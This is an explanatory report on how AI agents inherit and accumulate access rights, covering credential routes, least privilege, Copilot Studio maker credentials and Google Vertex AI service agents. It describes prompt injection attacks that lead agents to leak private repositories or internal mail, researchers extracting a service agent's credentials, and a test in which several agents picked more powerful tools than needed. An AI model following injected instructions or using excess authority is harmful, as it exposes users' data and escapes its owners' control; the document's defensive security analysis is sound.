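# How AI agents inherit and accumulate access rights

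## How an AI agent comes to hold access rights

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code, sort mail and compile reports, and nearly all of that work requires access to restricted systems such as mailboxes, databases and cloud accounts. Administrators wrote the access rules for those systems with people and conventional programs in mind. An agent usually works through an existing account, or through one that a platform creates for it without a particular task in mind. Understanding an agent's access therefore means knowing what that account can do, whose name it is in and who revokes the access when the work ends.

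### From a tool call to an action

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that searches the web, sends an email or executes a command.

Their example is a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime (the software around the model) assembles a prompt from the request, the chat history, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here the weather service and a place. The runtime parses that text, calls the tool and appends the result to the list of messages. The model then runs again on the longer list and may name the spreadsheet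 tool this time. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its limit on steps.

An AI model generates text, and the runtime acts on that text by executing a tool. The tool must present credentials for an account to the system it is accessing. When an agent edits a spreadsheet, for example, the storage service checks whether that account may write to the file. Unless the credentials also identify the agent, the service cannot distinguish the agent's request from a person's.

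### The terms

Most of the vocabulary for access rights is half a century old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and so "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A principal can be a person, a program or a service. Their glossary uses the term "protection group" for a principal that several people use. When a department shares an agent that runs under one employee's account, that account can become something like a protection group without anyone deciding that it should.

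A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading a given database; writing to the same database requires a separate permission. A grant is the decision, recorded in a system, that gives a principal one or more permissions, and revoking the grant removes them. A credential is the password, key or token that lets its holder use the permissions attached to it. Anyone who copies a key can use its permissions without any change to the record of grants. A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person.

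OAuth is a standard that lets an application access a user's account without learning the password. The user signs in to the service and approves a request, and the service issues the application a token. The token's scopes list the kinds of access it allows. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth as its primary method for authorizing agents, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But scopes define access only broadly. In an example from *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026), a user wants an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The agent's token permits sending mail but doesn't specify the summary or the recipient, and the mail service checks only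 that the token is valid.

An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, through its own permissions and through every credential, tool or other agent it can reach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates this with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user supplies an older type of access token with the broad "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can open. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two read-only tools in that repository.

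An agent's permissions can also affect what others are able to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another principal's access to it. A reviewer who checks that agent's permissions one at a time may find nothing alarming.

### Five routes to the same database

Parkinson and colleagues distinguish authority that a user delegates to an agent from authority that an organisation issues to the agent's own managed identity. Identifying who is accountable for an action requires finer categories, because the person delegating authority may be the agent's builder rather than its user, and because agents get some credentials without anyone deciding to grant them.

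In the most familiar arrangement, the agent acts as its user. It holds the user's token, or runs on the user's computer under the user's login, and can do whatever that token or login allows. The logs then attribute the agent's actions to the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation when outside services cannot detect the agent, and recommends a token that identifies both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that exercises it, so that logs can record both. NIST's post *Back to the Future* describes running an agent under the user's local login as common and convenient, but objects that it undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who took an action.

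An agent can instead act as the person who built it, its maker. To set up the agent, the maker signs in to the mail system and the customer database, and the platform saves those connections with the agent. When a colleague later asks the agent a question, it uses the maker's rights to find the answer, and may draw on records that the colleague's own account could not open. The database log records the request under the maker's name, though the maker may know nothing about it.

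Some cloud services give the agents they run an identity by attaching a service account, often a default one. The agent then has whatever permissions the provider or an administrator gave that account. The log entry shows that a program acted under the service account, but if several agents share the account, it does not show which one. Partly for this reason, Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) advises against reusing service accounts and recommends a dedicated identity with a named owner for each agent.

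An agent can also gain access through stored or discovered credentials. It may read a key that a developer put in a configuration file, or come across one that somebody left for an unrelated purpose. NIST warns that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs, and that any person or service with access to a static key can use it. It also warns that an agent with narrow permissions may still gain more by finding an orphaned credential, though its post gives no count of how often this happens. When an agent uses such a key, the log shows the account the key was created for, which may belong to someone who has never heard of the agent.

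Finally, an agent can act through another agent, as when one without access to the payroll asks one that has it to do a task. Saltzer and Schroeder's term "propagation" covers a principal who passes on access by authorizing someone else, but here no grant has to change, because the payroll agent does the work under its own rights and returns the result. The payroll system logs the payroll agent, so an investigator can find the requesting agent, and the person behind it, only if some record links each hand-off to the next. Hand-offs also weaken limits. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases between them.

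A single agent may use several of these routes at once, with a user's token for mail, a service account for the database and a stored key for an outside service. Microsoft says that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture, and that this stalls investigations even when the logs record which tool the agent called. Microsoft sells identity software and offers no figures to support this claim.

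### The confused deputy

Mixing authority from different sources caused trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also stored usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the billing file, and let the compiler overwrite the records.

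The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it wrote to the file on the user's behalf. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the person who ran it and its own licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. He considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. He also observed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added a permission. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it, so that a user could give the compiler only files that the user could already write to.

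Agents can be misused in the same way, and through many more inputs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack on the GitHub set-up described above, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attacker had no access to the private code, but the agent was using the user's token, which did. In this technique, which security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the agent reads, and the model follows it as though the user had written it. Hardy's compiler accepted a file name in one defined place, whereas an agent can pick up an instruction from any document it opens. Wei and Xiong accordingly describe an agent with a user's credential as "a deputy whose judgment is generated".

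### Least privilege and the accumulation rule

The standard remedy for excessive access, also from Saltzer and Schroeder's article, is to give every program and user only the privileges needed to complete the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the list of programs an auditor must examine when someone misuses a privilege. Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, presented the original pages to a university security class more than forty years after the article appeared.

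Keeping to it over time is a matter of bookkeeping:

authority tomorrow = authority today + permissions added − permissions revoked

excess authority = authority today − permissions the present task needs

Both lines deal with sets of permissions, so an addition counts only if the agent did not already have that permission. The subtraction in the second line assumes that the agent has every permission its task requires. Because the task appears only in the second line, excess can grow when the agent's task changes, even if nobody grants any new permissions. When an agent uses a person's account, every new grant to that person is also an addition for the agent.

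An invented example separates the two effects. A maker with 40 permissions builds a support agent that needs 3: to read support tickets, read order records and send replies. The agent runs on the maker's account, so its tools can use all 40 permissions, and it will use them for anyone who asks. The maker shares it with 500 colleagues. Some months later the company turns it into a refund agent, which still reads tickets and sends replies but must now also read payment records and issue refunds. An administrator adds those two permissions to the maker's account. Later the agent becomes a reporting tool that reads tickets and payment records and writes to a finance folder, which requires one more permission. Nobody revokes the permissions it no longer needs. The last two columns of the table show the same changes for an agent that starts with its own identity and exactly 3 permissions.

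| Stage | Task needs | Authority on the maker's account | Excess | Authority on its own identity | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for support | 3 | 40 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Shared with 500 people | 3 | 40 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Repurposed for refunds | 4 | 42 | 38 | 5 | 1 |
| Repurposed for reports | 3 | 43 | 40 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 40 unneeded permissions the agent ends up with, it inherited 37 and accumulated 3. Those 3 still matter, because a tool that writes reports can still read order records, email customers and issue refunds. Sharing the agent doesn't change its own totals, but it gives 500 people access to the 37 inherited permissions, or 18,500 person-permission pairs, rising to 20,000 by the end. The actual increase in access is smaller if some colleagues already have some of those permissions, and it would be zero if the agent acted as whichever user was using it.

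Counting permissions gives reading a calendar the same weight as deleting a database. Parkinson and colleagues suggest, as one possible scale, a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. On that scale, the first 37 excess permissions could score from 37 to 333. The researchers deliberately left confidentiality out of the weights, so reading medical files would still score 1.

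### Why additions outrun removals

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, the tool returns an error and the work stops. Somebody wants the result, and an administrator can fix the problem in minutes. A permission the agent doesn't need produces no error. Saltzer and Schroeder used a similar contrast to argue for denying access by default, in a passage that Levchenko also reproduces. They wrote that a faulty mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people detect quickly, while one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

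Microsoft describes how a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because the first use looks harmless. The work then expands to repairing the faults the agent finds, which takes write access, and the team grants wider access than it intended. Other teams assign administrator roles to get a pilot running and never revisit them. Asking a person to approve each extension is a weak safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The rate shows that users seldom refused, but not that they were careless, because many of the requests may have been reasonable.

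Removing a permission takes more work, because someone has to notice it, find out whether anything still depends on it, have the power to revoke it, and accept the blame if a process breaks. In the invented example, the maker's account holds the right to issue refunds, and the maker may now be using that right personally. An expiry date avoids most of this work, and Microsoft says that temporary access without one becomes permanent in practice. GitHub can issue applications tokens that expire after an hour and work only in named repositories, but an application can get another token for as long as the underlying grant remains in place.

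*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) analyses eight production agents. Its tests on three agent systems show that authority a user legitimately gave can likewise remain exploitable after the circumstances that justified it have changed. Matching each action to the original consent in finer detail reduced the exposure but did not eliminate it.

Employees were accumulating access rights before AI agents existed. An accountant who moves to the sales department gets access to the sales systems on the first morning but keeps access to the ledger, because removing it isn't urgent for anyone. NIST lists this "entitlements creep" among the reasons broad access persists in organisations that have been trying to narrow it for years. Employers also granted fairly broad access to begin with. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to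 practicality, because companies could not re-provision a person for every task and settled for permissions by job role.

### What changes when an agent holds the rights

Parkinson and colleagues point out that companies have tolerated surplus access partly because people don't use most of it, and cite an analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions. To misuse a forgotten right, an employee has to know it exists, think of a use for it and be willing to answer for the consequences. Earlier schemes that charged staff for risky access relied on fear of those consequences, since heavy spenders could expect an audit, but Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent does not fear one.

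An agent also chooses its actions at run time and can try another approach if one fails. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and cause unintended damage, such as deleting entire datasets. Some experimental evidence suggests that agents use more authority than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with lower privileges would have sufficed. Six of the 11 picked a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases, though the rate varied considerably between models.

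The second line of the accumulation rule is also hard to apply when an agent chooses its actions at run time, because the rule assumes that the task's needs are known. Wei and Xiong describe an agent that can draft a report either by working from approved records locally or by sending them to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly match the outside plan would satisfy least privilege on paper but still be excessive, because the local plan doesn't require disclosing the records. Wei and Xiong conclude that the unit of least privilege should be the plan. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

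*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* takes nearly the opposite view. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when the task is assigned, which no employer could do for staff. On this view, agents should be easier to restrict than people. The disagreement depends on how well a system can predict a task's needs from its description, and Parkinson and colleagues caution that such estimates can be too narrow as well as too broad. Narrow estimates will probably get more attention, because only they stop the work and prompt somebody to widen the permissions.

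## Microsoft Copilot Studio: agents that act with their maker's credentials

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents with little or no programming. An agent's maker often does the work the agent will help with, for example as a member of a support team, and already has accounts in the systems the agent needs. For each tool, the maker chooses from a menu whether the agent uses those accounts or asks users to sign in with their own. This single setting determines whose permissions the agent has.

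### Adding a tool and choosing its credentials

Many tools in Copilot Studio come from connectors, which pass requests to another service such as SharePoint, Outlook or Salesforce. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* describes how a maker adds one to an agent. The maker opens the agent's Tools page and picks a service, then an operation, such as reading the items in a SharePoint list. If there is no connection to the service yet, the maker creates one, usually by signing in. When configuring the tool, the maker can either fix its inputs in advance or let the model fill them in at run time.

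By default, users supply their own credentials for a new connector tool. The maker can change this in the tool's details by setting "Credentials to use" to "Maker-provided credentials". The setting applies to each tool separately, so the same agent can read a calendar with the user's credentials and query a database with the maker's.

Some connectors also offer tools in groups. The Outlook group for managing emails contains four tools that together retrieve, draft and send messages. A maker who only wants an agent to read mail may add the whole group because it is quicker, and the agent can then send mail as well.

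### One request under each setting

Suppose a colleague asks a support agent for a customer's contract, which is in a database that the colleague's account cannot open. If the agent is set to use end-user credentials, it shows a card or link asking the colleague to sign in to the database, unless an existing session covers it. The connector presents the colleague's credentials and the database refuses the request, so the agent cannot supply the contract. Microsoft describes this refusal as deliberate. Users who have access can later revoke the agent's permission on a connections page. Microsoft says the agent asks them to sign in again when their access tokens expire.

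With maker-provided credentials, the colleague never signs in to the database. The connector presents the maker's credentials, so the database returns the contract and probably logs the request under the maker's name. In a training course on agents that run automatically, Microsoft warns makers that the agent performs all actions "as you", even when other people use it. To identify the colleague, an investigator would have to match Copilot Studio's conversation transcripts to the database log, perhaps by time. By default, only administrators can open those transcripts, according to Microsoft's *Share agents with other users*.

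Makers have a practical reason to choose their own credentials. An agent that uses end-user credentials may work for its maker but fail for colleagues who have no account in the connected service. Duffy (2026), writing on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, had read-only access to ServiceNow, a service that companies use to manage IT requests, and wanted colleagues to get answers from it through an agent. A more obvious-looking control did not work, but a coworker who had met the same problem pointed out the "Credentials to use" setting, and changing it to maker-provided solved the problem. Duffy considered the maker's access sufficient for this agent. ServiceNow's administrators might well have agreed, but the steps Microsoft describes don't require a maker to ask them.

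### What sharing adds

A new agent is available only to its maker, so maker-provided credentials initially give nobody any extra access. The maker can then let named colleagues, a security group or everyone in the organisation chat with the agent by sharing it. The connected database doesn't record a new grant of access, because the requests still use the maker's account.

Microsoft lets coauthors edit, share and publish an agent, so a coauthor can bring in more users while the agent's tools still run on the original maker's account. A maker can also share the connection itself, with a permission called "Can use + share".

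In a February 2026 security post, Microsoft uses a help desk agent to illustrate ten common misconfigurations. The agent's maker, who works in a support team, connects it to a company database through an MCP tool so that it can look up customer information. The maker then decides that users don't need to sign in, because the agent is only for internal use. Microsoft says this simple agent has more than half of the ten risks.

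The post doesn't specify whose credentials the database tool uses. The agent doesn't identify its users, so it probably can't use their credentials. It most likely uses the maker's, although a shared system account is possible. If it does use the maker's, anyone with the link to the agent can query customer tables with a support employee's rights. The first step in Microsoft's instructions for maker-provided credentials is to put the agent on an authenticated channel, which this maker has not done. The instructions don't specify whether the platform enforces that step.

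The same post uses an older name for the maker setting, "author authentication", and warns that with it "every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions". Those permissions are an upper limit, because an agent can perform only the operations its tools offer. The help desk agent can't reach the maker's mailbox unless someone adds a mail tool. A tool set to read one fixed table exposes only that table. If the model chooses the table instead, the tool could expose every table the maker can read, and users can influence the choice through their requests.

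Microsoft presents the help desk agent as an imagined scenario. It says readers might be surprised how often such agents exist in real organisations but gives no count, and it uses the post to promote its security product, Defender. Customers can check for such agents with the Defender queries in the post. One lists published agents that use author authentication, and another lists MCP tools that run on maker credentials.

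### Which setting is the default

Microsoft uses "by default" in two senses. In its description of the automatic security scan, Microsoft says that connectors and flows (automated sequences of steps that an agent can run as a tool) use end-user credentials by default, meaning that a new tool is set up that way. In its guidance for administrators, it says that both end-user and maker-provided credentials are enabled by default, meaning that a maker may select either.

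The February post is harder to reconcile with them. It explains that makers may leave author authentication on during development because it is "the default setting of certain tools". But under "Mitigation", it says that tools use end-user credentials by default, and it does not name the exceptions.

A change in the connector default probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, since an older version of Microsoft's instructions also had connectors ask users for credentials. The post may have been referring to event triggers. An event trigger starts an agent when something happens elsewhere, such as a file arriving, and according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, it can use only the maker's credentials. This explanation is a guess, because Microsoft treats triggers separately from tools, and a setting with only one option is not really a default.

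According to the documentation, ordinary connectors and flows now appear to use the end user's credentials by default. The maker can switch to maker-provided credentials unless an administrator has removed that option. If the maker switches, the security scan shows a warning before publication, as it does when a maker turns off authentication or shares an agent with the whole organisation. The maker can still publish despite all three warnings.

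A November 2026 test fits this account. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) examined the exported files of a demonstration in which three specialist agents reach business data through one MCP server. Every call to the server ran under the signed-in user's connection. This shows that Copilot Studio agents do run this way, but not whether Gomez had changed the setting. Nobody had yet tested the agents with a second person's account.

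Gomez found that the platform's web portal showed the same server under each agent's tools, which made the agents' access look identical. The exported files, however, gave each agent a different list of permitted operations. The sales agent, for example, could not use the credit tools. Gomez also warns that Microsoft documents sharing and governance for two harnesses (its term for the software that runs the agent), so a rule on one page may not apply to a particular agent.

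### The administrator's block

Administrators can use the "Control maker credential options" setting in the Power Platform admin center to decide whether makers can give agents end-user credentials, maker-provided credentials or both. The setting applies to an environment, which is a container for agents and the policies that govern them, or to a group of environments. Both types of credentials are allowed by default, so makers can use their own unless an administrator changes the setting.

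This control reached customers slowly. Microsoft first planned a preview for early August 2025 and general release that autumn, according to a notice reposted by the IT company itelio. handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* reproduces a notice with a release date of 19 September 2025, and another notice on itelio's site gives 30 October. Microsoft's release plan lists 3 September 2025 for the preview and August 2026 for general release. A further notice on itelio's site gives the date as 25 August and confirms that the block would be off by default.

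When an administrator turns off maker-provided credentials, the change takes about a minute to spread and covers existing agents as well as new ones. Microsoft warns that every tool in the environment, including any flow an agent runs, then requires the user's credentials. New conversations prompt users to sign in to each connected service, and stored API keys stop working. An environment that belongs to a group cannot opt out of the group's setting.

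The block avoids much of the work that usually delays the removal of access. An administrator doesn't have to find the help desk agent, work out what its database tool does or persuade its maker to change it. Colleagues who could read customer records only through the maker's account lose that access. But useful agents may stop working for the same people at the same moment, and Microsoft advises administrators to prepare makers and users beforehand. An administrator who doesn't know how many agents depend on maker credentials has a good reason to leave the setting unchanged, at least until somebody has run the Defender queries.

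Microsoft has also planned a narrower measure. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a check that would prevent makers from sharing agents and flows that rely on "unsafe identities, such as maker credentials". According to a notice that itelio reposted, the check would apply when a maker designs, publishes or shares an agent, and its public preview would start on 24 July 2026. Microsoft scheduled general release for September, but it is unclear whether the release happened on time.

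If the check works as described, a maker could keep running a private agent on personal credentials, and the check would intervene only when the maker tried to share it. That would target the harmful combination of maker credentials and shared access more precisely than the block does. It would also go further than the existing warnings, which leave the decision to the maker.

### Agents with no user present

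Some agents run with no user available to sign in, such as one that compiles a report every night or responds whenever an email arrives. Microsoft says in its guidance on event triggers that every action of such an agent needs working maker authentication, and warns on its page about the block that scheduled and background agents will fail without it. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, therefore recommends maker-provided credentials for all autonomous agents, with minimal privileges and regular monitoring, as for a service account.

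Maker credentials can also be reasonable when a user is present. Microsoft suggests them for low-risk lookups, such as finding a support team's phone number from a postal code or checking the weather. If everyone who uses the agent is allowed to see the information, making each person sign in adds work without protecting anything.

However, anyone who can cause the event that triggers an automatic agent can start it. If the trigger is an incoming email, that may include strangers. Microsoft's February post describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent with an email tool send internal data to an outside address. If that agent runs on maker credentials, the data could be anything its tools can read through the maker's account. Makers can reduce the exposure by narrowing the trigger's conditions, and administrators can prohibit event triggers altogether. Microsoft's *Add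 an event trigger* says that makers see a warning about the author's credentials before they publish such an agent. If makers also let colleagues chat with the agent, those colleagues may be able to use the same credentials.

The argument that background agents need their maker's credentials is weaker now that users can authorise an agent in advance. D365Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* reproduces a notice in which Microsoft promised this for June 2025. Each user of a shared agent would provide credentials, and the agent would respond to events on that user's behalf. In a later notice, reposted by itelio, Microsoft announced a public preview for 30 July 2026. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) lists January 2027 for the general release of a related feature that lets people use an autonomous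 agent without being able to edit it.

Advance authorisation suits an agent that sorts each employee's own mail better than one that writes a nightly report on the whole company. The report belongs to no particular user, and the few employees who can read all the data it needs probably have many other rights as well.

### A dedicated account instead

For jobs of that kind, an organisation can give the agent its own account. In the older version of its connector instructions, Microsoft said the author setting could hold "credentials for a proxy account" instead of the maker's. On its current sharing page, Microsoft suggests using a service principal (an identity registered for an application) if the connector supports one, or a connection that belongs to the environment and runs under a shared identity. In *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*,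 Moore (2026) announced agent accounts for Copilot Studio in October, for agents meant to outlast any one person's role or tenure.

If an agent uses a dedicated account instead of its maker's, an administrator can limit that account to what the job requires. The connected service can also record the agent's account in its log, and the agent gains no access when the maker is promoted. In the hypothetical example of a support agent shared with 500 people, they would be able to use 3 permissions through it instead of 40.

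But they would all reach the same 3. A colleague barred from customer records could still read them through the agent if the dedicated account has access to them. Only end-user credentials limit the agent to what the person asking is allowed to see, so a dedicated account is a poor substitute for them in a chat agent that handles restricted data.

Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* acknowledges that dedicated accounts can accumulate permissions too. They also take more effort at the outset, because somebody has to create the account, decide what it may do and look after it, while the maker's login already exists.

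The administrator's block does not appear to distinguish a maker's personal login from a carefully limited account. According to Microsoft, it prevents the use of "any type of stored credentials", and every tool call then depends on a live user sign-in. A proxy account saved under the maker setting would presumably fail too. The block applies to whole environments, so an organisation could turn it on where employees share chat agents and keep background agents in another environment, on dedicated accounts and with tight limits on sharing. Microsoft recommends the block mainly for sensitive or production environments where makers share agents with other people.

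### When the maker changes job or leaves

An administrator can transfer an agent from its maker to a new owner through a programming interface. According to Microsoft, the new owner then receives owner permissions over all the agent's components, and the previous owner loses access to the agent. Microsoft's pages on reassigning an agent do not mention the maker's connections, and its transfer instructions include no step for replacing the credentials behind the agent's tools.

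What happens to an agent when its maker leaves or changes jobs probably depends on whether the maker's account stays active. If the company disables the account, connected services should eventually reject its credentials. The agent's tools then fail, and somebody is likely to notice. If the maker only moves to another department, the account stays active and the agent may well keep using it, including any rights the new job adds. If ownership of the agent is transferred, the former owner might be unable to open it even though it still acts in their name. They may still be able to revoke the connection from their own account, if they remember it exists.

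The queries in Microsoft's February post would return this agent only in the longer list of all published agents that run on author authentication. The queries for dormant connections that use author authentication and for agents whose owners have disabled accounts would miss it, because people still use the agent and the maker's account still works.

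## Google Vertex AI: agents that receive their access from the cloud platform

Vertex AI is Google's cloud platform for building and running AI systems. Google folded it into a larger product, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Recent documentation therefore uses the new name. An agent deployed there runs under an account that Google creates, with permissions that Google selects, unless the developer chooses an identity for it. The developer doesn't need to lend the agent a personal login, which makers can do in Copilot Studio. Early in 2026, two groups of security researchers published studies of what Google's default permissions allowed.

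### Service agents

Google calls this kind of account a service agent. It is a service account that lets one of Google's services work with a customer's resources and, despite the name, is not an AI agent. Google Cloud gives the example of Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs and needs access to some of their resources in Pub/Sub, a messaging service.

Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* divides service accounts partly by who creates and manages them. Customers create and manage user-managed accounts. Google creates default service accounts automatically, but customers are responsible for managing them. Service agents are the only type that Google both creates and manages. Google creates them as a customer enables and uses services, and sometimes grants them roles (named sets of permissions) automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Create and grant roles to service agents*.

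### How a new agent gets its account

To deploy an agent, a developer needs a Google Cloud project, which holds a customer's files, databases and programs. The developer also needs a role in that project that allows use of the platform. The developer writes the agent's code, often with Google's Agent Development Kit, and submits it to Google, which packages the code and runs it on a service now called Agent Runtime. The service was called Agent Engine during the two studies.

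The developer can specify the agent's identity in the deployment request. Otherwise, the agent runs as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, which Google creates automatically, so the developer never has to decide which files the agent may read.

The developer's own access doesn't limit the agent's. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that a deployed resource acts under its own identity, whose permissions determine what it can reach. A developer who cannot open the payroll files may therefore deploy an agent that can. In its description of the service agent's role, Google warns that permission to create an agent "implies read access" to the files in the project's Cloud Storage. Unlike in Copilot Studio, the person who gains access may be the one who built the agent.

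The storage permissions may have come from the deployment process. In one of Google's two standard methods, the developer's software first uploads the agent's code to a Cloud Storage bucket (a container for files), and the platform has to fetch it from there. Google cannot know in advance which bucket a customer will use. If this guess is right, the running agent keeps a permission that only the platform needed, and only during deployment.

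### What Unit 42 could read

*Double Agents* is a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers deployed their own AI agent in a controlled environment and obtained the credentials of the service agent it ran under. Those credentials let them read all the data in every Cloud Storage bucket in the project.

Unit 42 names four permissions behind this access. `storage.buckets.list` and `storage.buckets.get` let the service agent find every bucket and read its settings, while `storage.objects.list` and `storage.objects.get` let it list and read the files in each bucket. None of the four allows writing or deleting, so Unit 42's heading "From Agent to Storage Admin" overstates the result. Read access is still a risk, because a company may well keep backups, contracts and customer records in the same project as an agent that needs none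 of them.

The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own restricted repositories. The researchers downloaded the agent service's core software packages and found other packages they had not known about. An ordinary user account could not access the same repositories, which indicates that the access came with the service agent. The researchers could also read storage in the separate Google-managed project where their agent ran. Files there contained the names of further internal locations, including a restricted bucket that the credentials could not access.

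One bucket stayed closed, so SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* overstates the access when it describes it as unrestricted access to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI. Google also told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering the software packages used in production. An attacker could have studied Google's code for weaknesses but, if Google is right, could not have used this account to plant malicious code in other customers' agents.

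The storage finding is well supported, because Google's list of the role's permissions includes the same four permissions. But the researchers wrote the malicious agent, so their study shows what a compromised agent could have reached and gives no evidence that anyone compromised a customer's agent. An attacker would first need to run code inside one. Unit 42 suggests that attackers could disguise malware as a helpful ready-made agent for developers to deploy, but it cites no case of this on Vertex AI. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that protect against such attacks.

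As in Copilot Studio, the model can use the account only through the agent's tools, but malicious code inside a tool could use the account directly.

### Permissions and scopes

A request to a Google service succeeds only if both the account's permissions and the scopes on its OAuth token allow it. The permissions determine what the account may do to a particular resource, and the scopes determine which Google services the token can be used with.

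Unit 42 found that the default scopes, which customers could not edit, covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. But Google had not granted the matching permissions by default, so the agent could not read anyone's mail or documents. Unit 42 calls the missing permissions an effective security boundary but considers the scopes a structural weakness.

The concern is that the scopes would offer no protection if somebody later granted the missing access, which an employee could do for an ordinary reason. Google instructs customers to share a Google Sheets file with another of the platform's service agents if they want to use the file as a data source. If an employee shared a spreadsheet with the Reasoning Engine Service Agent in the same way, the Drive scope would presumably already be in place. Any other agent using that account could then gain the same access, even if the employee had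 only one agent in mind.

### Who could borrow a service agent's rights

Unit 42 deployed its own agent and says little about what access an attacker would need to start with. Two months earlier, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), researchers at the security company XM Cyber, had examined that question in *Double Agent*. They described two ways for people with limited rights in a project to obtain the wider rights of a service agent.

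Their first finding was that someone with permission to update an existing agent could add code that would run with the rights of the same Reasoning Engine Service Agent. Those rights covered stored files, chat sessions and the memories that agents keep between conversations. Someone who maintained one agent could therefore read what users had told other agents in the project.

The second finding involved Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads machine-learning work across several computers. A person with the read-only Viewer role could take full control of the main computer in a cluster. Through a different service agent, that person could then read and write data in Cloud Storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The service agent's role also included permission to issue credentials for other accounts, but its token's scopes blocked this. In the Gmail case, the scopes were broad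 and missing permissions limited access.

Shparaga and Hasson classify the first route as a confused deputy attack, which exploits the problem Hardy described. Their tests, like Unit 42's, show that the route worked, but they report no attack on a customer.

When the researchers reported both findings, Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. That reply is easier to defend for the first finding, because anyone who can change a program's code can usually make it do whatever its account allows, and administrators should consider this when granting that permission. Google now warns about permission to create an agent in its description of the role, but doesn't mention permission to update one.

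The Ray finding is harder to accept as intended behaviour, because an administrator who gives a colleague the Viewer role would reasonably expect that person to be able to look at resources but not change data elsewhere in the project. Shparaga and Hasson advised customers to check who had the Viewer role and restrict the permissions involved.

### What Google changed

After Unit 42's report, Google also revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents. It changed the Agent Development Kit's deployment process too, and Unit 42 says that its original code may no longer work as a result. Google's main advice to customers was to replace the default service agent with their own service account, an arrangement it calls "Bring Your Own Service Account".

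As of July 2026, the role of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent still included all four storage permissions. SecurityWeek's headline describes the security issues as addressed, but Google's better documentation didn't remove those permissions. According to Google Cloud, the role also allowed the account to create and delete endpoints, through which deployed models receive requests, and to fetch tokens for reading connected Git repositories, where companies keep source code. The role had no BigQuery permissions, although Google warns that some of the platform's service agents can read all the BigQuery data in a project.

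Unit 42 calls the Vertex AI permissions excessive. Google Cloud says in *Workload Manager service agents*, which concerns another product, that the predefined roles it gives service agents contain the minimum permissions they need to function correctly. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Google chooses the default permissions before it knows an agent's task, and the account has to work for any agent a customer might deploy. An agent that only converts currencies needs far fewer permissions.

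### What a new agent gets today

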